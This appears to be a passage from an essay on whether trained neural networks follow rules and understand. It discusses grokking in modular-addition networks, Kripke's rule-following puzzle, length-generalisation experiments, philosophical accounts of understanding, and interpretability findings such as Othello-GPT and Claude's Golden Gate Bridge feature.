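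Early in training, the network answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the rest, and this continued for thousands of passes through the data. At around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. This late generalisation is called grokking, and Stein and Raidl count it among the puzzles of training. The word comes from a science fiction novel by Robert Heinlein, where it is an alien term for deep understanding. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) report in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a researcher discovered the effect after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

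The change was much less sudden inside the network. For the first 1,400 passes it memorised the examples. From then until about 9,400 the circle mechanism grew, but accuracy on unseen pairs didn't visibly improve. Over the next few thousand passes the memorised answers faded from the weights, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply. The main cause seems to be weight decay, which, during training, keeps shrinking all the weights unless the effect of the examples counteracts it. The circle mechanism works with smaller weights than the memorised answers need. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never grokked. When the researchers supplied enough examples, the delay disappeared.

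This is close to a laboratory version of quus. The network gave the same answers to all the training questions after 1,400 passes as it did after 14,000, but only the later version could add the other pairs. Researchers could tell the two versions apart by inspecting the network, but not from its answers to the training questions. Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network relied on, they could examine saved copies from earlier in training and see the mechanism forming before the test scores changed.

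The two versions also fitted the examples about equally well. Training favoured addition over memorisation because the researchers had built in a general preference for small weights, which has nothing to do with arithmetic.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) taught addition modulo 59 to networks similar to those Nanda and colleagues had examined. They changed a component called attention, which normally lets a network vary how much it takes from each part of the input. They found the procedure just described, which they named the clock, when attention worked normally, and a different procedure, which they named the pizza, when they held it constant.

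The pizza procedure takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 and 5 add up to 2, and their halfway point lies towards 7. The numbers 11 and 3 also add up to 2, and their halfway point lies towards 1. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its halfway point on the straight line through 1 and 7, so finding the line gives the answer. Lines like this cut the face into slices. Opposite numbers such as 10 and 4 also add up to 2, but the procedure fails for them because their halfway point is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line.

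That weakness showed up in the network with constant attention, where the score for the right answer depended on how far apart the two numbers were, as it would under the pizza procedure but not the clock. When the researchers stripped this network down to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, because it failed completely on pairs at certain distances. With three circles, which have weak spots at different distances, it got 91.4%. Modest changes in a network's width or in the strength of attention could switch it from one procedure to the other, and some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza procedure in parallel. Two networks can therefore give the same answer to every sum but compute it differently.

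In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, studying whole groups of neurons together instead of one at a time. Both networks showed the flat disc that comes from adding two points on a circle, which is the pizza pattern. The researchers conclude that the clock, as described, doesn't arise in practice. If so, Nanda and colleagues were right about the circles and the final scores, but probably wrong about how the network combines the two numbers between those steps. Networks still vary on this account, because one that receives the two numbers side by side, without first adding them, forms a different shape.

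McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, go further and treat all these networks as versions of one general plan. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the sets overlap at the right one. They compare the plan to a standard search program, which remains the same search whether the programmer stores the items in a list or a queue. They also recall an earlier dispute over networks trained to combine reorderings of a list, in which researchers with identical set-ups reached incompatible conclusions about what the networks had learned.

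Part of this disagreement is about facts, such as the shape of the activity in a layer, and better measurement should resolve that part. But *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) points out that many different circuits can carry out one algorithm, so whether two networks have the same rule depends partly on whether "rule" means the circuit, the algorithm or just the table of answers.

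### What a mechanism can settle

Looking inside does answer part of the sceptic's challenge. A network that computed something like quus would need some component that treats large numbers differently, and researchers could find it. They could also simply try all 12,769 pairs. For this network, nobody has to wonder whether 68 + 57 will turn out to be 5. (The right answer modulo 113 is 12.)

But suppose that the network did output 5 for that one pair, because of a few stray weights. One could call this a mistake in adding, or equally say that the network flawlessly applied a rule with one exception, since the stray weights are as much a part of the network as the others. Nanda and colleagues have a reason to set such oddities aside, because cutting away everything except the five frequencies improved performance. But they measured performance against modular addition, a standard they supplied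 themselves, much as Kripke's designer did. As a copy of what the whole network does, the trimmed version is slightly worse.

One could reply that the circles are not just the researchers' preference. Five frequencies describe the network far more briefly than a list of 12,769 answers, whether or not anyone wants it to add. Kripke rejects an appeal to simplicity because simplicity may help someone choose between two hypotheses about what a person meant, but it cannot supply the fact that would make one of them right. This objection is less convincing for a network, where the compact mechanism is itself a fact. But a compact mechanism still doesn't supply a standard of correctness, just as Kepler's laws describe orbits compactly without making it a mistake for a planet to depart from them.

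The rule a network follows can also depend on what its labels stand for. Networks trained to multiply modulo 113 long looked disorganized compared with networks that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that such a network is orderly once the numbers are rearranged, because it turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat. If the places in this list are numbered from 0, 2 is in place 2 and 6 is in place 3. Adding the places gives place 5, which holds 5, the remainder when 2 × 6 is divided by 7. In the same way, multiplying the numbers from 1 to 112 modulo 113 has exactly the same structure as adding modulo 112. Two networks with identical weights could therefore in principle perform different operations, one adding and the other multiplying, only because people had attached different numbers to their inputs and outputs.

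### Sums longer than the training examples

Ordinary addition, unlike modular addition, has no last case to check. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (October 2026), Barman, Naim and Asher looked for failures in ordinary addition by training six language models on sums up to a set length and then testing them on longer ones. The models are small by current standards, with roughly 125 million to 7 billion weights. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

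In the table, the first figure in each pair is for ordinary training on text. The second is for training on text plus an encoding of each number's value. The three smallest models also had a special component for producing the digits of the answer.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy up to that length | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2% / 99.5% | 0% / 58.3% | 0% / 1.4% |
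| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4% / 100% | 0% / 59.0% | 0% / 1.5% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% / 99.3% | 15.9% / 59.3% | 0% / 1.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% / 98.5% | 0% / 73.4% | 0% / 10.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% / 97.7% | 0.1% / 26.7% | 0% / 0.1% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% / 99.1% | 13.6% / 33.6% | 2.3% / 8.2% |

The researchers got the best result at the longest lengths with a different kind of help, marking each digit with its column. With these marks, which contained nothing about carrying, Qwen3-0.6B got 34.2% of sums right at three or four digits beyond its training, up from zero.

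Barman and colleagues gave larger models a written rule for adding one column at a time and asked them to apply it, recording every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right but only 39% at 35 digits, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82% to zero. Even the right answers often did not come from following the rule. Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote only zeros in the running answer at every step and then gave the correct total, 96,460.

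In a third test, models turned each word problem into a formula and applied the formula to new quantities. Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 of 214 problems. It applied 181 of these correctly with ordinary quantities, but only 90 when the quantities reached 13 digits.

Barman and colleagues argue that a system with the rule for addition should get gradually worse on longer numbers, as people do, instead of failing abruptly. This is a reasonable rough guide, but length tests both whether a model can represent a longer number and whether it can apply the procedure to it. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments do not fully separate these abilities. The column marks suggest that representation was a good part of the problem. The models tested were all small or mid-sized open ones, and the Qwen3 models had their step-by-step thinking mode switched off in the word problems and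 the test of the written rule. The results do not show how larger systems, or a model that can use a calculator, would perform.

An experiment like this can't confirm Kripke's argument either. His sceptic would be no more persuaded by a model that added thousand-digit numbers perfectly, since its answers would also be a finite record. The experiments do support a more ordinary conclusion, that a high score on sums of familiar length is weak evidence of how well a model will add longer numbers.

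Barman and colleagues consider the objection that training gives a model a disposition to add, and give Kripke's reply that nothing shows the disposition is for plus instead of quus. They also answer an objection from learning theory, where a learner may revise its guess as examples arrive. Someone checking whether every number in an endless series is positive can assume so until a negative one turns up, and will change their mind at most once. Barman and colleagues respond that this assumes "positive" keeps its meaning as the series grows, which the sceptic denies.

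Their argument about inductive bias is weaker. Inductive bias is whatever in a network's design or training favours some rules over others that fit the same examples. They grant that such a bias can help, and regard their column marks as a case of it, but say it does not amount to a general ability to follow rules. That is true, but every learner has such biases, including children. Weight decay, for example, was enough to take a small network from memorising to adding. The argument therefore counts against the idea that examples alone determine a rule, and much less against machines in particular.

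### Who does the correcting

In the solution he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke gives up the search for a fact inside the person and asks instead when other people may say that someone means plus. Roughly, they may say so when that person's sums agree with theirs often enough, and they may no longer say so if the person's answers are too strange. On this view, correctness depends on a community that checks and corrects its members, and it makes no sense to ask whether a person considered entirely alone is following a rule.

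Training resembles a practice of this sort in that it corrects wrong answers, but the network that adds modulo 113 was corrected only on the 30% of pairs in its training set. Its answers to the other pairs are right or wrong because the researchers meant it to add. Correction also changes the weights without the network having to register that an answer was wrong, whereas a pupil who learns of a mistake can look for the same mistake elsewhere or dispute the marking.

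Barman and colleagues see a gap here too. A speaker answers to an ongoing practice, whereas a model under test faces only a benchmark, which they describe as a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases. But a language model in use is not in that position. People tell it that it is wrong, it often produces a revised answer, and developers may use the complaint in later training. Beckmann and Queloz note that on some philosophers' accounts, a system's states can count as correct or incorrect simply because others assess them, and that language models plausibly meet this condition both in training and in use. (Other accounts look to the functions that training gives those states.)

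This condition is too easy to meet to show that a machine follows rules. People also assess calculators and return faulty ones to the shop. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same arrangement, arguing that because people do all the correcting and bear all the responsibility, a language model produces outputs that others judge but takes no part in judging them. On this view, following a rule means holding a position among people who can challenge one another and suffer consequences. Fenoglio adds that no behaviour could show that a machine holds such a position, however capable it became, though future institutions might conceivably give it one.

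Fenoglio is right that a standard is more than a regularity. But children gain their place in the practice of adding through their abilities. Teachers start to treat children as answerable for their sums once the children can find their own errors, use a correction in new cases and explain why an answer is wrong. Researchers can test a machine for these abilities. The network that adds modulo 113 has none of them, and its mechanism implements addition much as a calculator's does, except that no engineer designed the circuit. A language model that finds an error in its own sum and can defend the correction against a mistaken objection has at least some of the abilities that lead teachers to hold a pupil to the rule.

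## What counts as understanding

A teacher can require a pupil to follow the rules of long division well before the pupil understands them. Such a pupil has the practical ability to divide. Understanding why the method gives the right answer is different, because it means grasping the reason. Understanding arithmetic means understanding a whole subject, including how division connects with multiplication, fractions and much more. A person who has never divided anything may still understand the sentence "divide 91 by 7", because that only requires knowing English.

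A machine with a learned rule might have some of these without the others. MENACE has at most a little know-how. The network that adds modulo 113 knows how to add, in whatever sense a machine can know how to do anything, and it makes sense to ask whether it understands that very small subject. There is little reason to think it understands why, since it produces only sums, and nobody has found anything in it that represents one fact as the reason for another. A language model could in principle have all four. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, recommends asking first whether such a model understands the language, and then whether that gives it any understanding of the world. Critics and defenders of these models often treat these as one question.

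Most philosophical accounts deal with understanding a subject or a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), for example, discusses languages only occasionally. Five cases are useful for testing these accounts: MENACE, a pocket calculator, a student who has memorised a proof, a strong chess player who cannot explain a move, and an imaginary machine that holds conversations by looking up every reply.

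### Grasping how things hang together

Jonathan Kvanvig holds that people understand a subject when they grasp the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information about it. The information has to be true, and the way they put it together has to fit their evidence. Someone who knows the date of every battle in a war, but not how one led to another, understands little of the war.

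Kvanvig's connections hold between pieces of information, while Stephen Grimm's are actual dependencies between things in the world. A mechanic who understands engines has something like a map of these dependencies, and can use it to anticipate whether and how a change in one part will affect the others, even in an unfamiliar engine.

The two also disagree about luck. Kvanvig imagines a history book about the Comanche that is full of errors, and a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth. He thinks this reader could come to understand the subject. In *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, Grimm (2006) argues that understanding is a kind of knowledge and that luck can undermine it just as it undermines other knowledge. This disagreement matters little for trained machines, because each adjustment in training responds to the examples. If the examples are accurate,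 a network's success is not due to this kind of luck.

The word "grasp" causes more trouble, because if it names something only a mind can do, machines are ruled out without being examined. Grimm (2005), in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, complained that philosophers usually leave the grasping "to the imagination". The accounts that follow differ mainly in how they explain it.

### Abilities

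Alison Hills explains grasping a reason by what a person can do with it, which she calls cognitive control. Suppose a house burned down because of faulty wiring. Someone who understands why it burned down believes this explanation and, in suitable circumstances, can do six things:

- follow another person's explanation of the fire;
- explain the fire in their own words;
- conclude from the faulty wiring that a fire was likely;
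- draw a similar conclusion in a similar case, such as a barn with frayed cables;
- give the wiring as the explanation when they hear about the fire;
- give the corresponding explanation in the similar case.

A child who has only been told "it was the wiring" can repeat the explanation, but will probably get stuck at the barn.

Some philosophers doubt that these abilities distinguish understanding from knowledge. Emily Sullivan points out that ordinary knowledge takes ability too. For example, a driver who knows that a traffic light is red would also have got the colour right if it had been green. Kareem Khalifa similarly regards the abilities involved in understanding as ordinary. If they are right, a machine that can know things needs no extra faculty to understand them.

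In Henk de Regt's account, which comes from the philosophy of science, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory they have the skill to use. One sign of that skill is seeing roughly what the theory implies without doing the exact calculation. For example, a physicist who pictures a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can tell at once that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. A calculator, by contrast, computes an exact sum without first estimating how large the answer should be.

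De Regt separates this skill from the feeling of understanding, which he considers neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil has found that people often think they understand how a helicopter takes off, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly wrong. So the lack of an "aha!" moment is no evidence that a machine fails to understand, and if it says it understands, that is only weak evidence that it does.

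### Block's lookup table

Abilities show up in behaviour, but a famous thought experiment suggests that behaviour is not enough for understanding. The philosopher Ned Block used it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, so the thought experiment bears on understanding too.

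Block imagines programmers who list every hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is finite because people can type only so many strings of letters in an hour. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might use the ones Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the user answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth, and so on. The machine can converse sensibly for an hour on any subject, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

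No one could build the table of conversations that Block imagines. Block starts from an estimate that there are 10^30 grammatical 20-word sentences and arbitrarily supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation of 100 sentences then allows 10^1500 possibilities, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he needs only a logically possible machine, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is a fair reply when the target is a definition, but the table's size limits what the example can show about real machines, because a program that fits in a data centre and talks sensibly about anything for an hour cannot be using such a table.

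*Behaviorism and psychologism*, by Hanoch Ben-Yami, argues that Block draws the wrong lesson from his machine. Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but holds that its linguistic behaviour shows this and that the process behind the behaviour is irrelevant. This argument requires some difference between what the machine and an intelligent speaker would say or do, and Block designed the machine to show no such difference during the hour-long test.

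Block argues that the machine falls short mainly because its replies merely echo its programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He says that a machine that learned and solved problems for itself would have intelligence of its own.

Echoing seems to be only part of the problem. MENACE learned which moves to favour, but that doesn't make it understand noughts and crosses any better. Like Block's machine, it has a separate entry for every situation, with nothing connecting the entries. Block accepts that his table might conceivably come into existence without programmers. He says the machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, but admits that he can't say much about what this richness is.

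Block's machine is a difficult case for Hills. In an hour's conversation it would follow an explanation of the fire, rephrase it and give good answers about the barn. Hills could answer that the machine believes nothing, or that its replies don't come from any control over the connection between wiring and fires. Both answers are reasonable, but they depend on what happens inside the machine.

### Compression

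In *Understanding as Compression*, Daniel Wilkenfeld proposes what should be inside a system that understands. He describes a fellow graduate student who memorised a long logic proof before an exam so that he could write it out as fast as possible. If the student had forgotten even one trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers much less. She knows the rules of the logical system and the general strategy of the proof, and she can rebuild the rest.

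Wilkenfeld holds that understanding something means being in the logician's position. One person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller, accurate stock of information. What counts as useful depends on the context; knowing which fonts a logic textbook uses, for example, will not normally help anyone understand logic.

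He measures the size of the stock with a method from computer science called minimum description length, which adds two quantities:

total length = length of the rule + length of whatever the rule leaves out

Suppose a string of 1,000 digits alternates between 0 and 1, except in ten places. Writing it out takes 1,000 bits. If stating the rule takes 50 bits and recording the position of each exception takes about 10, the total is about 50 + 10 × 10 = 150 bits. A longer string of the same kind would need a longer list of exceptions, but the rule would stay the same length. A lookup table has no such rule, so it grows with every case added.

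The measure explains what is wrong with the student, MENACE and Block's machine. Michie supplied the symmetries that save MENACE some boxes. The measure also helps explain why understanding is useful. A rule that fits every quirk in a set of measurements repeats those quirks in its predictions, so a shorter rule that makes a few errors on the measurements often predicts better.

The calculator is the hard case for this account because an eight-digit calculator can add any of 10^16 pairs of numbers with a small circuit, which is superb compression. Wilkenfeld treats understanding as a state of persons, so he need not conclude that the calculator understands addition. He also says that compression will normally count only if it is of a kind people could use. For example, a computer might shorten a proof by spotting runs of repeated symbols, but no person could rebuild the proof that way. He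 considers this tie to human minds a merit of the account, to the extent that understanding is characteristically human.

This restriction excludes the calculator by narrowing the subject of study, without identifying anything the calculator lacks. If a neural network rebuilt the soundness proof from the same few essentials as the logician, anyone who denied that it understood would need a reason other than compression.

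### Consciousness

One candidate is consciousness. Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, starts from cases in which someone believes something fully without grasping it. For example, a person can check every step of a proof and know that the conclusion follows, but see how it follows only on a later reading.

In another case from Bourget's *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*, a twelve-year-old called Tara reads that the Sun's volume is 1.3 million times the Earth's. She believes it and is good enough at mathematics to reason about it, but she grasps how large the Sun is only when she sees a scale drawing. Bourget argues that the drawing changes her experience without a matching improvement in her reasoning about the fact, so grasping cannot consist in better reasoning. He concludes that to grasp something is, with some qualifications,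 to have it in consciousness.

Tara probably does gain some abilities. After seeing the drawing, she could likely notice at a glance that a poster of the solar system was badly out of scale, which she could not have done from the number alone. Some of Bourget's other cases also seem at first to fit an ability account better. He describes a woman who knows all about slaughterhouses and eats meat anyway, until she visits one and becomes a vegetarian. The most obvious change is in how she uses what she knows. Bourget grants that in some cases it isn't clear at first what changes in consciousness, but he argues that his theory can cover them all.

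On Bourget's view, people working with large numbers mostly grasp symbols and the rules for handling them, and have at best a weak grasp of the numbers themselves. Most people can see immediately that 7 × 100 = 700, but even someone who knows binary has to work out the same fact when it is written as 111 × 1100100 = 1010111100. He argues that the notation would make no difference if people grasped the numbers themselves. If he is right, a calculator's failure to grasp large numbers hardly distinguishes it from the person using it, though the person still consciously grasps something, if only the symbols.

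John Searle also denies that computers understand, but for a different reason. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a program handles symbols by their shape, not their meaning. He later added that a state can be about something in its own right only if it could, at least in principle, become conscious. Neither philosopher requires constant consciousness, since a person who is fast asleep still understands English. But on either view, a machine that could never be conscious could never understand, whatever research revealed about the rule it had learned.

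### Two accounts for machines

Freeborn leaves consciousness out on purpose, and proposes a deliberately thin notion called systematic understanding. A system has it, with respect to some property of a target, insofar as it meets four conditions:

- It contains an internal model that is good enough for the purpose.
- The model tracks the property without memorising it.
- Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect the model to the target.
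- The system itself can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

In a program that recognises cats, the links include the steps that turn light into numbers and the step that turns the highest score into the word "cat". They must operate automatically and be fixed in advance, so that nobody can add a flattering interpretation afterwards. To check for memorisation, researchers can change details that should make no difference, such as the background of a photograph, and see whether the answers stay the same. Compression helps, but it is not enough, because a network might compress its examples by using an irrelevant feature. If most of the cats were on sofas, for example, labelling every picture of a sofa "cat" would be a short and fairly successful rule.

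Systematic understanding comes in degrees. In Freeborn's example, Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions gave him a little understanding, because he could fill in the gaps between observations. Kepler had more, because he could derive the positions from an ellipse, and Newton had still more, because he could derive the ellipse from a law of force. Freeborn thinks that neural networks often achieve this kind of understanding, but that it tends to be "fractured", or spread over many patches that each work locally but are rarely unified by a small set of reusable principles.

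Whether a system meets the fourth condition can depend on what counts as part of the system. Freeborn trained a small network on 262,144 points in and around a doughnut shape, each labelled with a number that is zero on the surface. The network learned a surface with exactly one hole, although no single example contains any information about holes. But a separate program has to draw the learned surface before anyone can count its holes. Freeborn includes that program in the system in the main text but calls it the investigator's tool in a footnote. If it is a tool, the network fails the fourth condition, because it has learned a surface with one hole but never works out anything about the hole.

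Beckmann and Queloz designed their account for language models. They start from the same idea as Kvanvig and Grimm, that to understand is to see connections, and distinguish three levels according to what a model connects:

- Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing. A model has it if a single feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions, in several languages and perhaps in pictures. The feature should respond most strongly to that bridge and not to bridges in general, and the model should actually use it in producing answers.
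- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of facts that change.
- Principled understanding connects many facts through a compact mechanism that makes it unnecessary to memorise them one by one.

Different parts of a model can be at different levels of understanding. A model might use a general method to add small numbers but memorised phrases to write birthday greetings. Beckmann and Queloz therefore think it is more useful to ask which mechanism handles a particular task than whether the whole model understands.

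### The five cases compared

The philosophers discuss only some of these cases themselves. Most of the verdicts below come from applying their conditions, and a few are debatable.

| Account | MENACE | Block's machine | Calculator | Student with a memorised proof | Player who cannot explain a move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kvanvig, Grimm | No | No | No | No | Probably |
| Hills | No | Yes, if behaviour is enough | No | No | Partly |
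| De Regt | No | Yes, if behaviour is enough | No | No | Probably |
| Wilkenfeld | No | No | No, because it is not a person | Very little | Yes |
| Bourget | No | No | No | No | Only if what matters about the move is conscious |
| Freeborn | Almost none | None | Some, of sums | Very little | Yes |
| Beckmann and Queloz | No | No | Unclear, as it has a compact mechanism but no concepts | Some concepts, but no principle | Probably |

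The accounts agree about MENACE and almost agree about the student. A stock of separate answers isn't understanding, even when the answers are right and the system learned them.

Hills and Freeborn differ on the chess player because Hills includes explaining in one's own words among the abilities involved in understanding, and the player can't do that. Freeborn uses chess grandmasters as an example of tacit understanding, which a person has without being able to put it into symbols. Another example is a physicist catching a ball, who adjusts to its flight in a fraction of a second without solving any equations.

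The oddest result is that, by Freeborn's conditions, the calculator seems to understand something about sums. It has a compact mechanism that mirrors the structure of addition, its keys and display provide fixed links, and it works out answers that nobody stored in it. Many people will take this as proof that the conditions are too weak. Freeborn could reply that the calculator's understanding is extremely narrow, and that a thin notion of understanding is bound to include some simple cases.

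### Disagreements about machines and about a word

Everyone in this debate agrees on what a calculator does. Whether we call its performance a thin kind of understanding changes no prediction about it, so that dispute is about the word. The same is true of Wilkenfeld's restriction of understanding to persons. Freeborn explicitly offers a technical notion and does not claim to analyse the ordinary one. Someone who prefers a richer notion can accept every finding about a network that meets the thinner one.

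Other disagreements are about the machines. Without first settling what "understanding" means, researchers can investigate whether a network has a compact mechanism for a task or relies on something closer to a lookup table, whether its answers hold up when irrelevant details change, and whether it can apply what it learned about a house to a barn. Whether a machine is conscious is also a question about the machine, but there is no agreed way to test it.

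Bourget would object to treating his dispute with Hills as verbal. He uses "grasping" for whatever real feature his examples share, much as chemists use "water", and people can be wrong about what that feature is. This works if the examples share a single feature. But if Tara's case depends on experience and the slaughterhouse case on the use of knowledge, there are two features, and a dispute over which one to call "grasping" would be verbal.

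None of these accounts requires anyone else to comprehend the system that understands. Hills comes close, because she expects someone who understands to be able to explain, and other people can presumably follow the explanation. But they only have to follow an explanation of the fire, not of how the speaker's brain produced that explanation. Wilkenfeld ties understanding more closely to human minds, since a rule compressed in a way no person could use would normally not count. Even so, he asks only whether a person could think with that sort of compression, and an observer need not have worked out what the system is doing. Freeborn values representations that other people can inspect, criticise and build on, but treats them as part of a higher ideal of scientific understanding, which the physicist catching a ball does not meet either.

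## What has been found inside trained networks

The network that adds modulo 113 shows that training can produce a compact mechanism, but it covers only 12,769 sums. Most learned rules deal with something larger, such as a game, the motions of the planets or everything people write about. Such a rule might be a compact model of its subject, or it might be a set of shortcuts that happen to work on the training cases. Researchers have tried to find out which by examining networks' internal activity and testing them on new tasks, with mixed results.

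### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence for a compact model comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Black can open at C5, for example, because the white disc on D5 then lies between C5 and the black disc on E5. One move can flip discs along several lines, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show which colour now occupies a square.

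Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from Othello games. It had 60 symbols, one for each square where a player can place a disc, since the four centre squares are already filled when the game starts. They gave it no rules and no picture of the board, and nothing about the symbols showed that C4 is next to C5. One version learned from about 110,000 games between expert players, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves.

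In games outside its training data, the version trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on expert games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that open at C5. Its error rate was 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal activity. The best linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of that activity, was wrong 20.4% of the time, while the best non-linear probe, which has an extra layer of its own, was wrong 1.7% of the time. A non-linear probe might compute the board from traces of the moves, so the researchers also tried this kind of probe on a network with random weights. Its error there never fell below 25%, which suggests that the information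 about the board came from Othello-GPT's training and not from the probe.

To find out whether the network used this internal board, the researchers adjusted its activity in 2,000 test positions until the probe read a different state on one chosen square. They then compared the network's top choices with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. In the half of the positions that could arise in real games, it made 0.12 mistakes on average, compared with 2.68 if its choices had not changed. In the other half, which no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 mistakes instead of 2.59. The second result is more impressive because no game in the training data could have contained those boards, so the network must have had some general way of getting from a board to its legal moves.

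### The climate-model objection

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that the network represents the board. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a comparison with climate models, which calculate quantities such as wind and pressure at many points. A climate model may have no variable for the jet stream, but someone who knows what a jet stream looks like can find one in the numbers. Nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. Likewise, a clever enough probe might find an Othello board in a network that has no real representation of one. This objection had some force in 2022, when only the non-linear probe worked.

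A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg trained linear probes to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than as black or white. These simple probes recovered the board almost perfectly.

A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. A linear probe that has only m and t to work with computes a score of the form

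score = am + bt + c

and should give a positive score for black and a negative one for white. The two black cases (m and t both 1, or both −1) have scores that add up to 2c. But the two white cases also have scores that add up to 2c. The first total would have to be positive and the second negative, so no choice of a, b and c works. A network can therefore store the board very simply and still defeat a linear probe that looks for colours. "Mine" and "yours" also suit the task better, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players.

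This answers much of the sceptic's objection, because the network's next layer can directly use any information that a linear probe can read. Each layer, like the probe, starts by taking weighted sums. Beckmann and Queloz add that the directions the probes found for neighbouring squares are close together, so a plot of them looks roughly like the board. This is weaker evidence, because Li and colleagues saw a jumbled version of the same grid when they probed an untrained network, and nobody has shown that Othello-GPT uses the layout.

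Beckmann and Queloz also reply that changing the internal board changes the moves. By itself, this doesn't separate Othello-GPT from the climate model, because altering the winds that make up a simulated jet stream would also change the simulated weather. The interventions are convincing when combined with the linear probes. The network has a separate, readable value for each square, and the moves it chooses depend on those values in the way the rules of Othello require.

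Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the finding to other models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned similar features.

Othello-GPT learned more than an internal board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that the network seemed to rely on the board less towards the end of a game, and suggested that simpler tricks may be enough once few empty squares remain. Other researchers found such tricks in 2024, including neurons that track how far the game has gone and favour moves that are common at that stage, such as those on the edge of the board. Othello is also very easy to model because it has only 64 squares, three possible states for each and no hidden information.

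### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Language models are trained on much less orderly material. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic looked for features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. They could not find them by examining neurons one at a time, because a layer in a large model represents more features than it has neurons, and each neuron takes part in many features.

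Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to separate a model's features. This is a second network trained to reproduce the activity of one layer of the model. The activity passes through a much wider layer, and training penalises the autoencoder unless nearly all the units in that layer are close to zero, so it has to rebuild each pattern of activity from a few units. The texts that activate a unit most strongly often have something obvious in common. The team found millions of features this way, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

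Beckmann and Queloz, who use this feature as their example of conceptual understanding, describe three tests of it:

- Sensitivity: the feature responded to the bridge under many descriptions, such as "the colored bridge in SF", in several languages and in pictures.
- Specificity: it reached its strongest activity only for that bridge, not for bridges or landmarks in general.
- Causal role: the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form. Instead of answering that it was an AI without one, Claude replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

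The test of causal role shows that the feature can influence what the model writes. It is weaker evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use, because the feature never normally reaches ten times its maximum. Anthropic's experiment swapping Texas for California is better evidence of ordinary use, since it replaced one step in a particular answer and the model gave the answer expected from that replacement.

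Researchers also disagree about how reliable sparse autoencoders are. Some of the features may be artefacts of the method, and the number of features depends on settings the researchers choose. With a wider autoencoder, one feature often splits into several more specific ones.

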